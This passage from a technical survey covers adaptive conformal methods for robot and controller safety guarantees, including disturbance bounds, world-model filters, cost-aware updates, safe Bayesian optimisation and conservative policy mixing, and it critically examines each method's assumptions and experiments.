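where $\eta$ is a step size and $e$ is again 1 for a miss. This version moves the threshold itself instead of $\alpha_k$, so a miss raises it.

The planner needs a limit on the disturbance at every instant, but a short, strong gust could add only a little to the accumulated error. The engineer therefore supplies an upper limit $L_d$ on how fast the disturbance can change. A disturbance that peaks at $D$ then takes at least $D/L_d$ seconds to build up and adds at least $D^2/(2L_d)$ to the accumulated error in that time. If the accumulated error is at most $q$, and $q$ is small enough for this build-up to fit within the half second, $D$ is at most $\sqrt{2L_dq}$. For example, $q = 0.2$ metres per second and $L_d = 4$ metres per second cubed give a limit of 1.26 metres per second squared. As with the Lipschitz margins in the previous section, $L_d$ has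 to come from outside the experiment.

If the planner always finds a permitted plan, the long-run share of plans that are safe for their whole half second is at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee is stronger than an average over single steps, but it doesn't specify when the failures occur, and it applies only to very long flights. The simulated flight lasts five seconds at 20 steps per second, so each threshold gets about nine updates. With a constant step size $\eta$, the error bound for nine updates is above 1, and so uninformative, unless $\eta$ is more than an eighth of the largest possible score.

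The quadcopter had to pass through a narrow gap between two spheres in changing wind, with $\alpha = 0.1$. With the network adapting, the disturbance stayed within its limit 98.77% of the time, which matches one miss in 81 checks, and the quadcopter reached its goal. With the network's weights frozen, coverage was 94.0%, but the margin was too wide for the quadcopter to enter the gap. A standard disturbance estimator had only 50% coverage, and the quadcopter hit an obstacle. The comparison shows that adaptation can help by improving the model, which makes the margin smaller. It is a weaker test of the theory, because the flight was short and the simulated force includes random noise that jumps from one instant to the next, so no value of $L_d$ is valid.

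Learned models of camera images pose the same problem on a larger scale. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses a world model, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts the next latent state. The score is the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the network computes from the next image. The adaptive update turns these scores into a radius, and the filter evaluates an action by the least safe latent state within that radius of the prediction.

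The model was trained on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then tested with an added slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. Ensemble disagreement stayed low throughout the zone because none of the ensemble's members had been trained on such a surface. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time, while the earlier filters tested let it crash. This is direct evidence for using observed errors instead of disagreement. However, the method can react only after an error occurs, so it would have no time to avoid an obstacle right at the edge of the zone.

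Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to anything real. The cap removes the infinite margin that Gibbs and Candès's bound depends on, so Cao and Bansal's theorem instead assumes that the new trajectory is exchangeable with a set of calibration trajectories. A drive through a slippery zone is not exchangeable with drives on a normal surface, so the theorem does not cover the case that motivates the method.

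### Counting harm as well as misses

The adaptive update responds in the same way to a prediction error that does no harm and to one that causes a crash. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replace $e_k$ in the update with

$$e_k\,(1 + w\,c_k)$$

where $c_k$ is the severity of a safety violation, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst, and $w$ is a weight that the engineer chooses. With $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$ and $w = 4$, a harmless miss lowers $\alpha_k$ by 0.0475 as before. A miss that causes a violation of severity 0.5 lowers it by 0.1475, and it then takes 59 hits to recover instead of 19.

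The long-run average of the new quantity equals $\alpha$. The filter permits an action only if the predicted safety value is at least the margin, so a violation can happen only if there is a miss. Wu and colleagues conclude that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most $\alpha$ and the average severity is at most $\alpha/w$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $w = 4$, the average severity is at most 0.0125.

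The argument holds only if there is a permitted input at every state the system can reach, including states outside the safe set. A car that has left its lane would need an input predicted to return it to the lane in one step, with the full margin to spare. Wu and colleagues say that a recovery policy such as emergency braking provides such an input, but braking cannot return the car to its lane in one step. If the controller brakes anyway and the model correctly predicts that the car will still be outside the lane, the step counts as a hit, and the update narrows the margin during a violation.

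They tested the method on four simulated systems for 10,000 steps, with tasks that reward leaving the safe set. At the same $\alpha$, it had fewer and milder violations than the standard update on all four, but slightly worse task performance. The table gives some of the results for a car that has to climb a hill. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | $\alpha$ | Steps with a violation | Average severity | Task cost (scaled) |
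|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard update | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware update | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| Standard update | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware update | 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.00007 | −1.88 |

The standard update with $\alpha = 0.01$ did better in all three columns than the cost-aware update with $\alpha = 0.1$. So on this task, at least some of the new method's advantage comes from being more cautious at the same $\alpha$, and an engineer could also get more caution by lowering $\alpha$ in the standard update. A fairer comparison would match the methods on task cost.

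The same kind of average can replace the RKHS norm in safe Bayesian optimisation. In 2023 Yunchuan Zhang, Sangwoo Park and Osvaldo Simeone published an algorithm related to SafeOpt that raises the scaling factor $\beta$ after an unsafe trial and lowers it after safe ones. If $\beta$ becomes infinite, the algorithm returns to the inputs the engineer knew to be safe at the start.

Their guarantee limits the share of unsafe trials, whatever the properties of the unknown function. The limit always holds if the safety measurements are noiseless, and holds with a probability the engineer chooses if they are noisy. The engineer no longer has to guess a norm, but has to accept some unsafe trials. With a limit of 10%, up to two of 20 trials may be unsafe. That is reasonable if an unsafe setting means a poor product, but not if it can destroy the machine.

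### Limiting how far the policy moves

All of these methods let the controller change freely and correct the margin afterwards. Prinster and colleagues instead limit the change before the new policy acts. They start from a safe policy $\pi_0$, a random rule for choosing actions whose average loss is known to be at most $\alpha$. The loss might be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. An optimiser then proposes a new policy $\pi$, and the method uses a compromise between the two, which chooses an action $a$ with probability proportional to

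$$\min\big(\pi(a),\; b\,\pi_0(a)\big)$$

A small $b$ keeps the compromise close to the safe policy, and a large $b$ gives the optimised policy. The world's response to an action is unknown, but the learner can compute exactly how often each policy chooses that action. It can therefore estimate the loss of any compromise from the safe policy's data by giving more weight to the actions that the compromise would choose more often than the safe policy does.

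Suppose a robot can take a slow route or a fast one. The safe policy takes the fast route 10% of the time, and the optimised policy takes it 80%. In 100 trials under the safe policy, the robot had two violations in 10 trips on the fast route and none on the slow route. If the true violation rate on the fast route is 20%, the robot could take it half the time and still meet a limit of $\alpha = 0.1$. The method adds one imaginary trial that has the largest possible weight and ends in a violation, so it allows the fast route only about 34% of the time, with $b$ just above 1.

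The search starts with the smallest $b$ and stops at the first value whose estimated loss is above $\alpha$. This order reduces the selection bias, because the method never skips a policy that looks unsafe to reach a more aggressive one that looks safe. Some bias remains, since the same data determine both the estimates and the stopping point. The theorem accounts for it with an extra term:

$$\text{expected loss} \leq \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, L_{\max}-\alpha)\,\epsilon$$

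Here $L_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss, and $\epsilon$ measures the relative change in the chosen $b$ if one observation were replaced. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $L_{\max} = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the limit is 0.145.

This gives a guarantee for the next action, whereas the adaptive update gives one only for a long-run average. The guarantee still holds only on average over situations and calibration data, so it does not apply to any one situation. The exact weights require too much computation when the data come from several successive policies, and the experiments use approximations that the theorem does not cover.

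The method requires the distribution of situations in which the learner acts to stay the same, but a robot's next state depends on its last action, so a new policy leads to new states. An engineer could avoid this by treating a whole episode as one action, such as a choice of controller settings, and starting every episode under the same conditions. The policies must also be random and give some probability to the same actions, which rules out a filter that always picks the closest permitted input.

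One experiment chooses which records to add to a training set. Its three data sets include measurements of a robot arm, but none of the experiments controls a machine. When rule-breaking choices were limited to 20%, the method kept them at that rate and still reduced the model's prediction error. In another experiment, a language model proposes sequences in a simulated version of molecular design. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. With a loose limit, above 60%, it found slightly better sequences than with no limit, probably because it wasted fewer trials.
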